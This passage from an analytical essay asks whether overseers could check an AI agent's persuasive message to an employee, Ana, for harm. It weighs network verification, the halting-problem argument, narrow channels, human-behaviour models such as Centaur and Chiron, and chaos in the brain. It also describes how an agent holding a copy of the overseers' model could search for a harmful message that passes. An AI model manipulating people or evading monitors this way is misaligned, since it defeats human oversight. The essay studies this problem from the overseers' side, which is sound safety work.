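Her overseers' task is also harder because the agent's message doesn't have to stay close to anything, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to the original picture. If the overseers proved that Ana would respond in the same way to every slight rewording of the warm request, they would still not know how she would respond to the emergency message. Katz and colleagues also define a *global* form of robustness, in which similar inputs must give similar outputs everywhere, but they could prove it only for small networks.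 Even global robustness would not be enough for Ana, because the emergency message is not similar to the warm one.

Engineers can also retrain a network to make its robustness easier to prove, although this can reduce its accuracy. In Kaulen's tests, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labelled 84% of ordinary pictures correctly. A network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% correctly. Nobody can retrain Ana's brain in this way. Her employer could change the rules for granting access, but then the bound would come from the rules.

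### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that a complete guarantee of safety is impossible, however much computing power the overseers have. They start from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly for every program and input. The new argument shows that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

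1. Suppose a program called Harm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and afterwards does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if T stops, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it would contradict Turing's result, so Harm cannot exist.

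To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that the world can supply any input. A perfect model of people would not get around the proof, because the proof already assumes we know which step is harmful. Even with that knowledge, nobody can always decide whether the program will reach that step.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but points out that, like Rice's theorem, it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. We can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, and write its code in a form that makes proofs easier. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability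 of AI* (2020) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code.

A time limit also removes the halting problem. If the agent has an hour to write to Ana, the overseers can wait an hour and see whether it has written a message. They can then test the finished message without predicting anything about the program that wrote it. If the test takes too long, they can block the message.

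This last option shows why the conclusion about safety doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof rules out a test that is always right, but a cautious test could err only by rejecting safe programs. It would approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including many safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we must accept some "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate, but the theorem doesn't imply that any of those errors would be approvals of harmful programs. For example, a test that rejects every program never approves a harmful one, although it makes the AI useless.

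Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would have to go beyond those to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This judgement about which systems would be useful may well be right, but the theorem does not prove it. CSER accepts that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice. For a system with limited time and a limited set of messages, the main obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires, which the work on neural networks measures more directly.

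### A channel narrow enough to check

Overseers can reduce this computation by making M small. Suppose the agent may send Ana one message of 20 bits, a string of 20 zeros and ones, and she looks up its meaning in a codebook that the overseers wrote in advance. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible messages. If a perfect model takes one minute to simulate Ana's response to each, the overseers can test them all in about two years, one after another, or in about 18 hours on a thousand computers. The highest probability of harm they find is then the maximum over all possible messages, and they can remove any dangerous message from the codebook.

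This calculation assumes that each run of the model returns a probability. If a run returned only a yes or a no, as the real Ana would, the overseers would have to repeat it. To be 95% confident that they had missed no message with more than a 1% chance of success, they would need about 1,700 runs of each message, all ending in a no. A few hundred would be enough for a single message, but with a million messages, some dangerous ones would probably fail a few hundred times in a row by chance.

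Testing time also rises steeply with the size of the channel. At one minute each, testing every 30-bit message would take about 2,000 years. If the agent could send two 20-bit messages, choosing the second after seeing Ana's reply to the first, testing all 2^40 pairs would take about two million years. For free text or open conversation, a faster computer wouldn't help in practice. Overseers would need a bound that covers many messages at once, like those that verifiers provide for small networks.

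Even the 20-bit result holds only for the situations that the overseers simulated. A message that Ana would ignore on an ordinary morning might work when she is exhausted, so the overseers would have to test her other likely states. The agent must also have no second channel, such as a choice of when to send the message. And a narrow channel limits what people can learn from the agent. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the proposal to let an AI answer only yes or no, and note that the most secure arrangement could make the AI useless. Some *oracles*, AI systems restricted to answering questions, are designed with a narrow channel despite this loss.

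### How selection exploits errors in the model

So far we have assumed that the model is perfect. A real model would make mistakes, and an agent that searches through many messages may find them. The agent needs only one harmful message that the overseers' model wrongly passes as safe. Suppose the model passes one harmful message in 10,000. If the agent considers a million harmful messages, about 100 of them will pass.

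More generally, if the model wrongly passes each harmful message with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N harmful messages would pass is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

If the overseers' errors are independent and occur at a rate of ε = 1/10,000 per message, the chance of at least one error is 0.01% for one message, 63% for ten thousand, and nearly 100% for a million. To keep that chance below 1% for a million messages, the overseers would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

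The danger depends on whether the agent can test messages in private. If it has a copy of the overseers' model, or can build a good imitation, it can test its million candidates and send one that passes, which could be disastrous. Otherwise, it must submit messages to find out which ones pass, and on average the overseers would block about 10,000 harmful messages before one got through. They would presumably shut the agent down long before that. So the same error rate could be tolerable if the overseers keep their model secret and act on the messages it blocks.

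The figure of 100 is also only an average. The model will probably treat rewordings of one message alike, so a million candidates might amount to a few hundred distinct ideas, and perhaps none of them would pass. But overseers would normally estimate the error rate from ordinary messages, and that rate is likely to be higher for the strange messages a capable agent might try.

Ana's overseers therefore need to know a limit on the model's error for *every* message, whereas tests on past messages measure only the average error. If the model's probability of Y is always within δ of the true probability and never above p, the true probability can't exceed p + δ. An average error of δ doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may send a message for which the error is large.

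Any model of Ana would differ from her by far more than a rounding error, and even rounding errors cause problems in the verification of neural networks, where the model is a copy of the system itself. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a network's required property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. The verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

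## How accurately models predict people today

So far Ana's overseers have had either a perfect model of her or a model with an invented error rate. Researchers have built real models of human behaviour, most of them language models trained on records of what people did, and have measured how often the models' predictions are right. Nobody built these models to predict how a person would respond to a persuasive AI, but the results give some idea of how far from perfect a real model of Ana would be.

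### How researchers measure accuracy

A model may memorise its training data, so researchers test it on data they held back. The easier test uses *held-out people*, who took part in the same experiments as the people in the training data. The harder test uses *held-out tasks*, which are whole experiments excluded from training. Ana's overseers would need a model that passes both tests at once, because neither Ana nor the agent's message would be in the training data.

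For each choice, the model gives a probability to every option. The usual score is the average *negative log-likelihood* over N choices:

−(1/N) × Σ log p(the option the person chose)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 100% to the correct option scores 0, and one that gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69.

Even a perfect model would not reach a negative log-likelihood of 0. Ana grants 30% of warm requests from strangers. If nothing measurable beforehand distinguishes those requests from the ones she refuses, a forecaster who always predicts a refusal will be right 70% of the time, and no forecaster can do better. The best possible negative log-likelihood is 0.61. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy any model could reach given how inconsistent people's responses are.

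One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask people the same question twice, but how often their answers agree can understate it. If Ana answered the same request twice, independently, her answers would agree only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), even though a forecaster could be right 70% of the time. The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can measure. If Ana mostly grants requests after a good night's sleep, a forecaster who knew how she had slept could do better than 70%.

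A model can forecast a message's average effect on a group perfectly and still be useless for predicting its effect on a particular person. Suppose a message raises the share of people who agree to something from 50% to 60%. It may have persuaded one person in ten and left everyone else unchanged, or it may have persuaded everyone who would have refused and put off four-fifths of those who would have agreed. The average effect is the same in both cases, and an ordinary experiment can't distinguish them because it shows each person's response either with the message or without it, never both.

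### Centaur

The best-known general model of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and the session so far. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number.

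Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 earlier models, most of which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. They also tested on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, which are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Earlier models |
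|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where a comparison was possible. The scores in the first row mean that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 57% for the earlier models. The improvement is real but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single choice.

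Some of the models compared with Centaur were weak. In the game with three options, random guessing would score 1.10, so the earlier model, whose parameters had been fitted to a game with two options, did little better than chance. For the familiar experiments, Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters per competing model to everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur could adjust to a person's habits using her earlier choices in the session.

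The new tasks also differed in how new they were. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the game's structure. Psych-101 already contained gambling games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a bigger step, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all studies of it out of Psych-101.

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. In the nine studies they used, programmers read code and answered questions, such as what the code would output. Centaur's predictions matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama's did. So some of what Centaur learned from simple laboratory games carries over to more complicated work, although it could beat Llama without predicting programmers well.

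### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

In the main tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was given the person's actual choice before predicting the next. Overseers who simulated a whole conversation in advance would not have Ana's real replies to correct their model.

A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice from her past choices but bad at simulating the whole sequence. For example, a player might pick the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then pick the right-hand one 45 times. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule is run on its own predictions instead of her actual choices, it stays on the left forever and never produces the switch, which is what the experiment was about.

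Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one game, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did, but when each model played alone, Centaur adapted less to the change, and in some runs it never switched machines. This result is limited because the choices to be predicted came from a simple simulated learner, not from people.

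The other two tests used human data. The first was a gambling game in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the game went on. They found that it didn't improve as people did, or show the difference that people showed between short and long games. Both findings could be right, since a model can match people's average winnings without making the same choices at the same times.

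The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. People sort cards by a hidden rule and have to notice when it changes. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and its own choices were more humanlike. Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did.

Errors of this kind could add up for Ana's overseers. If the simulated Ana becomes suspicious at the third message but the real Ana doesn't, the rest of the simulation won't match the real conversation.

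### Does Centaur use what people were told?

Several critics suspected that Centaur had learned a shortcut. People's choices in a session follow patterns, so a model might predict the next choice from earlier ones without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested versions of the task that kept only the choices, and Centaur kept much of its accuracy. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. A person who read the misleading instructions would presumably have behaved differently, so a faithful model should have changed its predictions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's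 developers had not answered its questions about this criticism before publication.

A larger study supports the critics on one point and contradicts them on another. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text step by step. They report how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived, averaged over 27 experiments and eight of the models:

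| What the model could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with the details of stimuli and feedback blanked out | −12% |
| Choices only | −26% |

The models did worse than guessing when the text left out details of what the participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. So the models don't rely on past choices alone, at least on average. But some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar wording. Phrases such as "a shape" in place of "a small white triangle" were unlike anything in training, and a model may do badly on strange text even if the missing details don't matter to its predictions.

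The first step down is the important one for persuasion. Removing the instructions did little harm, probably because a model can often work out the task from the rest of the session. But a message asking Ana for access is more like an instruction than a coloured shape. Any effect it has comes from what it tells her and asks her to do. A model whose predictions barely change when someone rewrites the instructions could miss most of that effect.

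Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues make a broader criticism in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that it lacks the basic limits of human minds, and that even good predictions would not explain cognition. The second point came from simple experiments. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story on the site Kritik Bakis, Bowers's group found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

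Overseers might not care that a model explains nothing, provided its predictions are right. Namazova and colleagues make this point about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. It is a more serious problem if the model lacks human limits, such as forgetting. Suppose the agent writes to Ana for a month, and a detail in its last message contradicts something it wrote in the first week. A model with perfect memory might predict that Ana will notice the contradiction and refuse access, when she might have forgotten the earlier message.

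### How close the models are to the ceiling

Oh and Gobet also found signs that models like Centaur are near the noise ceiling for the experiments in their training data. They tested 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new people in familiar experiments, the eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their own rerun of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. With a different training setting, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur's score. Adding more participants improved the scores less each time. Models of such different sizes scored so similarly that their remaining error may well be noise in people's choices.

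It may also be structure that this training method can't find, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge. Nobody in their data took part in several experiments, so the data can't be used to measure how much better predictions would be for someone whose results from other experiments were already in the model's training data.

On 18 experiments outside the training data, however, the scores of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. An ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101 scored 0.869. Only three of the 14 trained models beat it, though all 14 had done so on familiar experiments. A model can therefore predict people nearly as well as anyone could in the situations it has learned about, but its scores there are weak evidence of how well it will predict them in others.

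### Predicting a particular person

Centaur has only one session of data on each person. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given a longer record of one person and prompted to answer as she would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The models' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, matched the real answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but many survey answers are easy to guess from a person's politics, age and religion. The 85% figure also uses people's own consistency as the standard, which can be lower than the true ceiling on accuracy, as in Ana's case.

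Other tests give less favourable results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 new studies run on both people and their digital twins, covering 164 outcomes. The people had each answered more than 500 questions before the studies. The correlation between a person's answer and her twin's averaged only about 0.2. Squared, that means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. A twin can match its human on most questions because most people give the same answers, and still be poor at predicting how she differs from others.

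In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on general language models by training one, Chiron, specifically to predict people. Chiron learned from questionnaire answers, essays, blogs and social-media posts. In training, it read part of a person's record and predicted answers that the researchers had withheld. It also learned to estimate 109 psychological traits, such as extraversion and anxiety, and to simulate groups of participants in social-science experiments.

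To test individual prediction, Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model they had built it from. They gave every model the same records of people who were new to all the models. The figures are the percentages of withheld answers that each model predicted exactly.

| | Chiron | Range of the four other models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 domains | 50.4% | 38.2–41.8% |
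| The 25 domains in its prediction training | 52.2% | 38.9–42.5% |
| The 4 domains outside it | 39.1% | 31.2–37.0% |

Given part of a person's record, Chiron got about half the remaining questions wrong, though predicting "agree" for someone who answered "strongly agree" counted as a miss. Its lead over the best rival fell from about 10 percentage points to 2 on unfamiliar questionnaires, which resembles Oh and Gobet's result. All the rivals were language models, so it is unclear how much better Chiron is than a simple statistical method, such as predicting the most common answer among people with similar records.

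Estimating traits from writing was harder. When Ye and colleagues compared Chiron's estimates with people's own questionnaire scores, the average correlation was 0.39, against 0.32 to 0.35 for the others. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences between people's scores, so an agent that knew Ana only from her posts might often be wrong about her. This supports Soberskeptic's remark about the social media profile in Yudkowsky's dialogue, at least for current methods. Self-reports are imperfect too, so some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaires.

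*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. The teams had thousands of variables on more than 4,000 American families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best entries reduced squared error by only about 20% for material hardship and school grades, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the most complex entries.

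Some of the same researchers later looked for the source of the error. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They distinguish error that would remain even with unlimited training data from error caused by having too little data to learn the right pattern. Better algorithms can't remove the first kind, which appears when important events happen after the data end or when the survey left out something that mattered.

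The challenge used methods from before modern language models, so its results are a poor guide to what AI could do with the same families now. Its task was also harder than predicting Ana in one respect, because six years of unseen events lay between the data and the outcome. An agent that wants an answer from Ana this afternoon faces far fewer unseen events, and it can ask her questions.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

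Experiments on groups are closer to what overseers want because a researcher assigns messages to people at random. The results therefore estimate P(Y | do(m)), averaged over people.

Language models can forecast many such results. In a 2024 working paper, later published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for the people they asked to make forecasts. It was also high for unpublished experiments, whose results the model couldn't have read.

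A high correlation means that the model puts the effects in roughly the right order, but it can still get their sizes wrong. Ye and colleagues found large errors in size when they ran simulated participants through 15 studies kept out of Chiron's training. They expressed the effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by how widely people vary within the groups. General language models tend to simulate people who are too alike, which inflates d. If a message moves the average answer by half a point and real people's answers vary by one point, d is 0.5. If the simulated people's answers vary by only a quarter of a point, the same shift gives a d of 2.

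| | Chiron | Three frontier models | Original Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d, over 25 effects | 0.22 | 1.25–3.90 | 0.80 |

Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of 42 comparisons, compared with 79–83% for the others. This was partly because Ye and colleagues had trained it on artificial participants whose answers they adjusted until the averages and the spread matched published results. The more capable general models did worse than the plain Qwen. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes such models helpful and agreeable, which narrows the range of their answers.

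Chiron's caution led it to miss more real effects than the other models did. Across 53 comparisons, it detected only 20 of the significant effects, while the others detected 29 to 31. It did correctly recognise 14 comparisons in which the real experiment had found no significant effect, while the others recognised between 2 and 5. Overseers who want to know whether a message could influence Ana would probably worry more about missed effects than about false alarms. The studies in this test were published, so any of the models may already have been trained on their findings.

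Human experts seem to be poor at choosing between persuasive messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues and asked people who work in politics to forecast them. The professionals did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than the public. GPT-4's high correlation came from a different task, predicting results across a mixed collection of experiments, where large effects are fairly easy to tell apart from tiny ones. Campaign messages on one issue tend to have small and similar effects, so picking the best one requires finer judgement. An overseer with professional experience may therefore still fail to spot the dangerous message in a batch.

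### Are any of these models causal?

In one sense, Centaur is more causal than a model fitted to the archive's correspondence would be. In most of the experiments behind Psych-101, the researchers chose what each participant saw, so what a model learns about the effect of a stimulus isn't confounded by the kind of person who tends to receive it. The same is true of the experiments Ye and colleagues used to train Chiron to simulate groups.

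The individual half of Chiron, by contrast, learns that people who give one answer also tend to give another, which is the P(Y | m) kind of knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested it by replacing the untidy habits in a person's record with tidy ones in three steps. The person's predicted interest in a job maintaining employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is a sensible inference about a tidier person, but it doesn't show whether persuading an untidy person to keep a tidy desk would make her any more interested in the job.

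Chiron's two main tests of prediction therefore don't cover deliberate attempts to influence a particular person. One tests predictions about particular people, but nobody tries to influence them. The other includes deliberate interventions, but on groups of simulated strangers. To screen messages for Ana, her overseers would need to predict how a new message would affect her specifically.

A model might still give right answers about interventions for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the situation changes. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Centaur works like a brain by using its internal activity to predict brain scans. Its predictions were better than those from Llama's activity, although in one of the two tests the average gain in correlation was only 0.007. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cautions that hidden regularities in the training data may have contributed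 to Centaur's success. If so, its accuracy would depend on new situations having the same regularities.

Using Centaur to improve models that people can read is a more promising route to causal knowledge. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture, which fitted the data as well as Centaur. A readable rule like this could support a bound over many inputs, like the rule about trust in the small model of Ana. But so far it covers only eight yes-or-no ratings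 at a time, and a persuasive letter has no comparable list of inputs.

The error rates in these studies come from questionnaires and experiments that researchers designed for other purposes. The rates are probably higher for messages that a capable agent has searched for. Bowers and his colleagues needed only simple tests to find inputs on which Centaur stopped behaving like a person. To measure the error rate for an agent's messages, researchers would have to let a strong AI search for messages that influence some harmless choice, have the model predict how people will respond, and test the messages on real people.

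## Chaos and noise in the brain

Better data may bring models of people closer to the noise ceiling, but no model can go above it. Ana's ceiling depends partly on her brain. If tiny disturbances among her brain cells can grow until they change her decision, nobody could predict that decision with certainty, however well they knew her.

### How fast small errors grow

The exponential growth of errors that makes a system chaotic can happen without any randomness. Start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 1.011, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.011. Someone who knows only the first 30 binary digits of the starting number loses one of them at each step. After 30 steps, she knows only that the number is between 0 and 1, even though she knows the rule exactly.

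In general, if a forecaster's error starts at d(0), then after t seconds it has grown to

d(t) = d(0) × 2^(t/τ)

where τ is the *Lyapunov time*, here the time in which a small error doubles. Researchers give it in seconds per bit, because each doubling costs the forecaster one binary digit. Suppose the forecast is useful until the error reaches D. Setting d(T) = D and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

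T = τ × log₂(D / d(0))

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so measuring the starting state twice as precisely adds only one Lyapunov time. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of evidence that accompanies Heninger and Johnson's essay, gives a Lyapunov time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per bit for the brain's electrical activity during an epileptic seizure. At 0.4 seconds per bit, measuring the state a billion times more precisely (about 2^30, or 30 bits) adds 12 seconds. If Ana takes a minute to read a message, a forecast that lasts the whole minute needs 150 bits, which means the initial error must be about 10^45 times smaller than the final error the forecaster can accept.

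Pinball is a more physical example. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about 5 each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper.

The growth law holds only while the error is small, since an error can't grow larger than the range of the system. The Lyapunov time is also an average, and a system can amplify errors in one state and shrink them in another. But the random motion of molecules constantly adds new disturbances to a real brain, so even a perfect measurement would go out of date.

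AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence couldn't keep track of this molecular motion because doing so would let it break the second law of thermodynamics. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in the nineteenth century that a being that could follow every molecule in a gas could break the law by sorting the fast ones from the slow ones. The argument slightly overstates what the second law rules out. The usual modern answer to Maxwell is that collecting and erasing so many records would use up whatever the sorting gained, so the law allows the tracking but makes it take a great deal of energy. In practice, a superintelligence still couldn't track the molecules in a living brain.

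### Where researchers have found chaos

AI Impacts, mostly following a 2003 review by the neuroscientists Henri Korn and Philippe Faure, finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at nearly every scale of the brain. Single nerve cells provide some of the clearest cases. The standard equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, periodic or chaotic voltages. Experiments on the fibre have shown similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical conditions that no living squid would experience. In *A nonrandom dynamic component in the synaptic noise of a central neuron*, Faure and Korn (1997) recorded the constant, apparently random input to one large neuron in living fish and found that it was partly a shifting mixture of periodic and chaotic phases.

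Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. AI Impacts takes its best example from the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem that helps control movement, and reports that uncertainty about activity there doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, measuring a billion times more precisely would extend a prediction by less than a third of a second. The original paper, *Experimentally determined chaotic phase synchronization in a neuronal system* (Makarenko and Llinás, 1998), does report chaos, but in tissue outside the animal and in rhythmic voltage changes too small to make the cells fire. *Quasiperiodic rhythms of the inferior olive* (Negrello, Warnaar and colleagues, 2019) combined recordings from awake mice with a computer model. Its results suggest that such rhythms, if they occur in awake animals at all, are brief and variable, so the figure of 5 to 10 milliseconds may not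 apply to a brain in use.

The same cells in the retina can respond regularly or chaotically, depending on what the eye is looking at. AI Impacts describes experiments in which salamanders and people saw a flashing light. Below 9 flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9, the responses alternated between two patterns, and above 12 they repeated every four flashes. Above 15 they became chaotic, and people said that the light flickered. This series of doublings is a well-understood route to chaos, so it is stronger evidence of chaos than irregular firing alone would be.

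The olfactory bulb, which processes smells, seems to do the opposite. In rabbit experiments by Walter Freeman and a colleague, its activity was chaotic at rest and became periodic when the rabbit detected a smell it had learned, with a different rhythm for each smell. AI Impacts presents this as one of its two best examples. In the Nautilus magazine article *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014), the biophysicist Kelly Clancy is more sceptical of Freeman's early work and says that he and his colleagues drew extreme conclusions from limited data.

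Most of the evidence about chaos in the whole brain comes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy* (Babloyantz and Destexhe, 1986) found chaos in the EEG of one human seizure. It estimated the dimension of the chaos, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the activity, at 2.05, compared with 4.05 in deep sleep. Chaos with so few variables is comparatively easy to recognise.

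Normal waking activity is much harder to classify. AI Impacts reports that some researchers find signs of chaos in it while others can reproduce the same signs with certain kinds of noise. According to Nautilus, no definitive test for chaos exists for biological data with many fluctuating variables.

The 12 seconds may not apply to someone like Ana at her desk. The Lyapunov time of 0.4 seconds comes from Babloyantz and Destexhe's patient, who was having an absence seizure, in which a person briefly loses awareness, and could not have read a message. There is no agreed figure for a brain like Ana's. It might lose information faster or more slowly, and different parts of it probably lose information at different rates.

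AI Impacts concludes that completely predicting a human brain is impossible, which is very probably right for the exact activity of every cell. But disturbances at the scale of atoms can affect behaviour only if every scale in between passes them on. A computer blocks them at the scale of its bits, because each circuit pushes a slightly wrong voltage back to a clean 0 or 1. AI Impacts thinks the brain has no such protective scale. It claims that an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour probably exists for some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but admits that this is hard to show. It knows of no evidence that molecules in the human brain amplify quantum effects, although some birds appear to use such effects to sense the earth's magnetic field.

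### One extra spike

A more direct way to look for amplification is to disturb a living brain slightly and see what happens. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers, and estimates that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to.

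If each of those spikes led to 28 more, there would be over 600,000 extra spikes after four rounds, and the cortex would have a seizure whenever a neuron misfired. That doesn't happen, so inhibition must cancel most of the increase. The total amount of firing can stay about the same even as the pattern of which cells fire, and when, becomes quite different. London and colleagues calculated that this process makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a way that carries no information. They concluded that the cortex probably works mainly with a *rate code*, in which the number of spikes matters rather than their exact timing.

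In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice, and recorded 100 to 300 nearby neurons to see how the disturbance spread. The light typically added one to seven spikes to the target neuron's activity, within its normal range. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons fired more than before, and fewer than 1% fired less. Since the microscope captured only about 5% of the nearby cells, they estimate that more than 450 neurons responded to each target.

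The response rose roughly as the number of added spikes to the power 0.3, so ten times as many spikes would only double it. It was also brief. From the activity of the other cells, a computer could identify with about 60% accuracy which of up to ten neurons the experimenters had stimulated, but accuracy fell quickly once the light went off.

Such a wide response doesn't prove that the cortex is chaotic. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced it in a simulated network near a *critical point*, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that can sustain itself. There, each spike leads on average to about one more, so a disturbance can travel far, but the average number of extra spikes does not grow exponentially. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, point out that the simulation was tuned to match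 the experiment, and that nobody yet knows why the cortex responds differently to artificial spikes and to its own. In *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), a news item from his institute, RIKEN, Taro Toyoizumi said that a butterfly effect in the brain was still debated.

A single neuron can affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reviews experiments in which stimulating one cell in a rat's motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in its whisker-sensing cortex changed the animal's behaviour weakly but detectably. In the second kind of experiment, the stimulated cell fires a rapid burst, a much larger disturbance than one stray spike. The results show that the brain doesn't average everything away, but they don't show that one neuron can change a decision about archive access.

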